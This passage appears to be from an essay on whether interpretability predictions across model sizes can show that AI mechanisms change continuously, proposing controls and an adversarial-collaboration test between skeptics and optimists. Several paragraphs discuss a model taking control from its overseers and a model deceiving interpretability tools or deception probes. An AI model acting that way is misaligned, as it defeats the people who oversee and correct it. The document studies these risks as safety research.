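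If a researcher correctly predicts an abrupt change, she has evidence that models are predictable but not that they change gradually. People often confuse the two. The training failure that Wortsman and colleagues predicted shows that an abrupt change can follow from a regular trend. For safety, predictability is usually more useful than gradual change. A developer who knows roughly where a probe will stop working can replace it or stop before that point. If the change is slow but unpredictable, the developer may not notice that the probe has become unreliable. A correctly predicted jump should count as evidence for Steinhardt's claim that jumps happen and against his pessimism about extrapolating trends.

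### What a failure means

A failed prediction may mean that the larger model works differently, as a skeptic would tend to conclude, or that the test was flawed, as an optimist would. Researchers can distinguish the main explanations if they plan controls in advance.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the measurement with new prompts, and compare training runs of the same size | The miss is no larger than the normal variation |
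| Bad matching criterion | Apply it to two runs of one size, and to models known to use different mechanisms | It rejects the first pair or accepts the second |
| Poor theory | Predict a model in the middle of the source range, using those on either side | The prediction fails there too |
| A change other than size | Repeat the test in a suite with the same data, architecture and training | The prediction succeeds |
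| A real break | Test sizes between the source and the target | Predictions hold up to some size and fail beyond it |

The third control is the easiest to run and probably the most neglected. If a theory built on the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models can't predict the 1-billion-parameter one, its failure at 12 billion is very weak evidence about scale. Success at 1 billion doesn't prove that the theory is good, because interpolation is easier than extrapolation, but it rules out the simplest explanation for a failure at 12 billion, which is that the theory fails even between the sizes it was built on.

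Controls also make an unexplained failure stronger evidence against continuity. In the invented figures above, a risky prediction fails 40% of the time even if continuity is true. Suppose controls would trace three-quarters of those failures to noise, a bad criterion or a poor theory, so that only 10% of predictions fail without explanation. Suppose also that 70% would fail without explanation if discontinuity is true. An unexplained failure then favors discontinuity by 7 to 1, compared with a little over 2 to 1 for a failure in a test without controls. An optimist who was 80% confident in continuity would drop to 36% instead of 64%.

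This works only if the researcher registers the controls along with the prediction. Otherwise the optimist can keep checking controls until he finds an excuse for a failed prediction.

### Beyond the sizes anyone can safely test

If a long series of risky predictions succeeded between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that none of those models could have overpowered its overseers. They would have a point, because the relevant change may be in the model's situation rather than its size. A model that sees a real opportunity to take control may use the same circuits for reasoning it never had occasion to do before. Olah's hopes for interpretability have a similar limit. As Hubinger reports them, checking a model's internals before release could help a lot as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools.

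Soares raises the different problem that a system's new abilities might not come from training. Humans gained most of their modern abilities through culture and textbooks, not genes. An AI agent that keeps notes for months could similarly acquire skills and plans that don't exist in its weights when researchers examine them. To meet this objection, researchers would have to predict agents' activations after long periods of work, as well as a fresh model's circuits.

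A run of successful predictions is still some evidence for continuity. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the theory connecting weak models to strong ones is untested, and these predictions would test it over part of the range. How much a skeptic should update depends on where she expects the break. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of a break in the next six generations of models, equally likely in each, and that predictions will succeed until then. After three successes, she should lower her overall chance of a break in those six generations to 33%. But her chance of a break in the next generation should rise from 8% to 11%, because she has ruled out the first three. If she thinks the break can only come when a model is able to defeat its overseers, she expects predictions to succeed until then, just as someone who believes in continuity does, so the successes give her no reason to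 update.

Successful predictions across several generations of models narrow the gap between the tested models and the dangerous ones, but they can't close it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but gives wrong answers for a spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light. The warnings were small, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. If the analogy holds, small errors that researchers can't explain deserve more attention than the number of successes.

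Researchers could also track whether their predictions get better or worse with scale by predicting the internals of a 1-billion-parameter model from one a tenth its size, then doing the same at 10 billion and 100 billion. If Olah's conjecture is right, accuracy should improve for a while and then decline as concepts become alien, and the decline would give some warning. Soares expects tools like these to "fall off a cliff", so steady accuracy would not reassure him.

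Even perfect prediction would meet only part of his standard. He thinks interpretability would solve the hard problems only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the system's architecture allowed people to aim it at a goal they chose, and the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. Predicting internals bears mainly on the first condition.

### A test both sides sign beforehand

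Psychologists sometimes settle disputes through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Proponents and skeptics of continuity could do the same:

1. The skeptics choose the mechanisms, preferably ones that form in post-training and matter for safety. The optimists study the smaller models and write the predictions.
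2. Each side gives every prediction a probability. They drop any on which the two probabilities are close, since those can't settle anything.
3. They agree on the matching criterion, the controls and the conditions that would void the test.
4. Each side states how likely it thinks mechanistic continuity is up to a named size, and what it will believe after each possible result. An outsider checks that these figures are consistent with the probabilities in step 2.
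5. People who belong to neither side run the code and publish everything. The two sides then repeat the test on the next generation under the same terms.

Getting the skeptics to sign could be difficult. Yudkowsky (2016) was already nervous about whether people could test such disagreements before the critical stage. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether he had made advance predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before reaching human level, Yudkowsky answered "not especially that come to mind" and explained that his model of the future doesn't usually yield such predictions (Ngo and Yudkowsky). In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), their reply to the book, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose company has a commercial interest in AI progress, make the broader charge that its story can't be falsified.

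The charge is only partly fair to Soares. He wrote in 2022 that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. But he hoped to recognize those thresholds when he saw them, and two sides can't agree in advance to a test that leaves them unspecified. He also conceded, as an inconvenient feature of his view, that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in. For a joint test, he would have to name a threshold, such as the ability to carry out a year of scientific research without supervision. If he declined, the test could still inform people who are undecided.

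When Barak asked in 2025 what evidence from current models would change his opponents' expectations, one participant named near-zero failure rates on safety tests, or a complete human understanding of GPT-2 Small, but said that neither would probably change their overall view. Both sides should therefore record their beliefs about how predictable a model's internals are separately from their beliefs about how safe it is to build much more powerful models. A test of internals bears directly only on predictability. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement about safety to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI will have, which measuring circuits cannot resolve.

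Optimists would also have to commit to acting on a bad result. A developer that plans to reuse a deception probe across model generations could agree that, if this test produces an unexplained failure, it will rebuild and revalidate the probe before releasing the new model.
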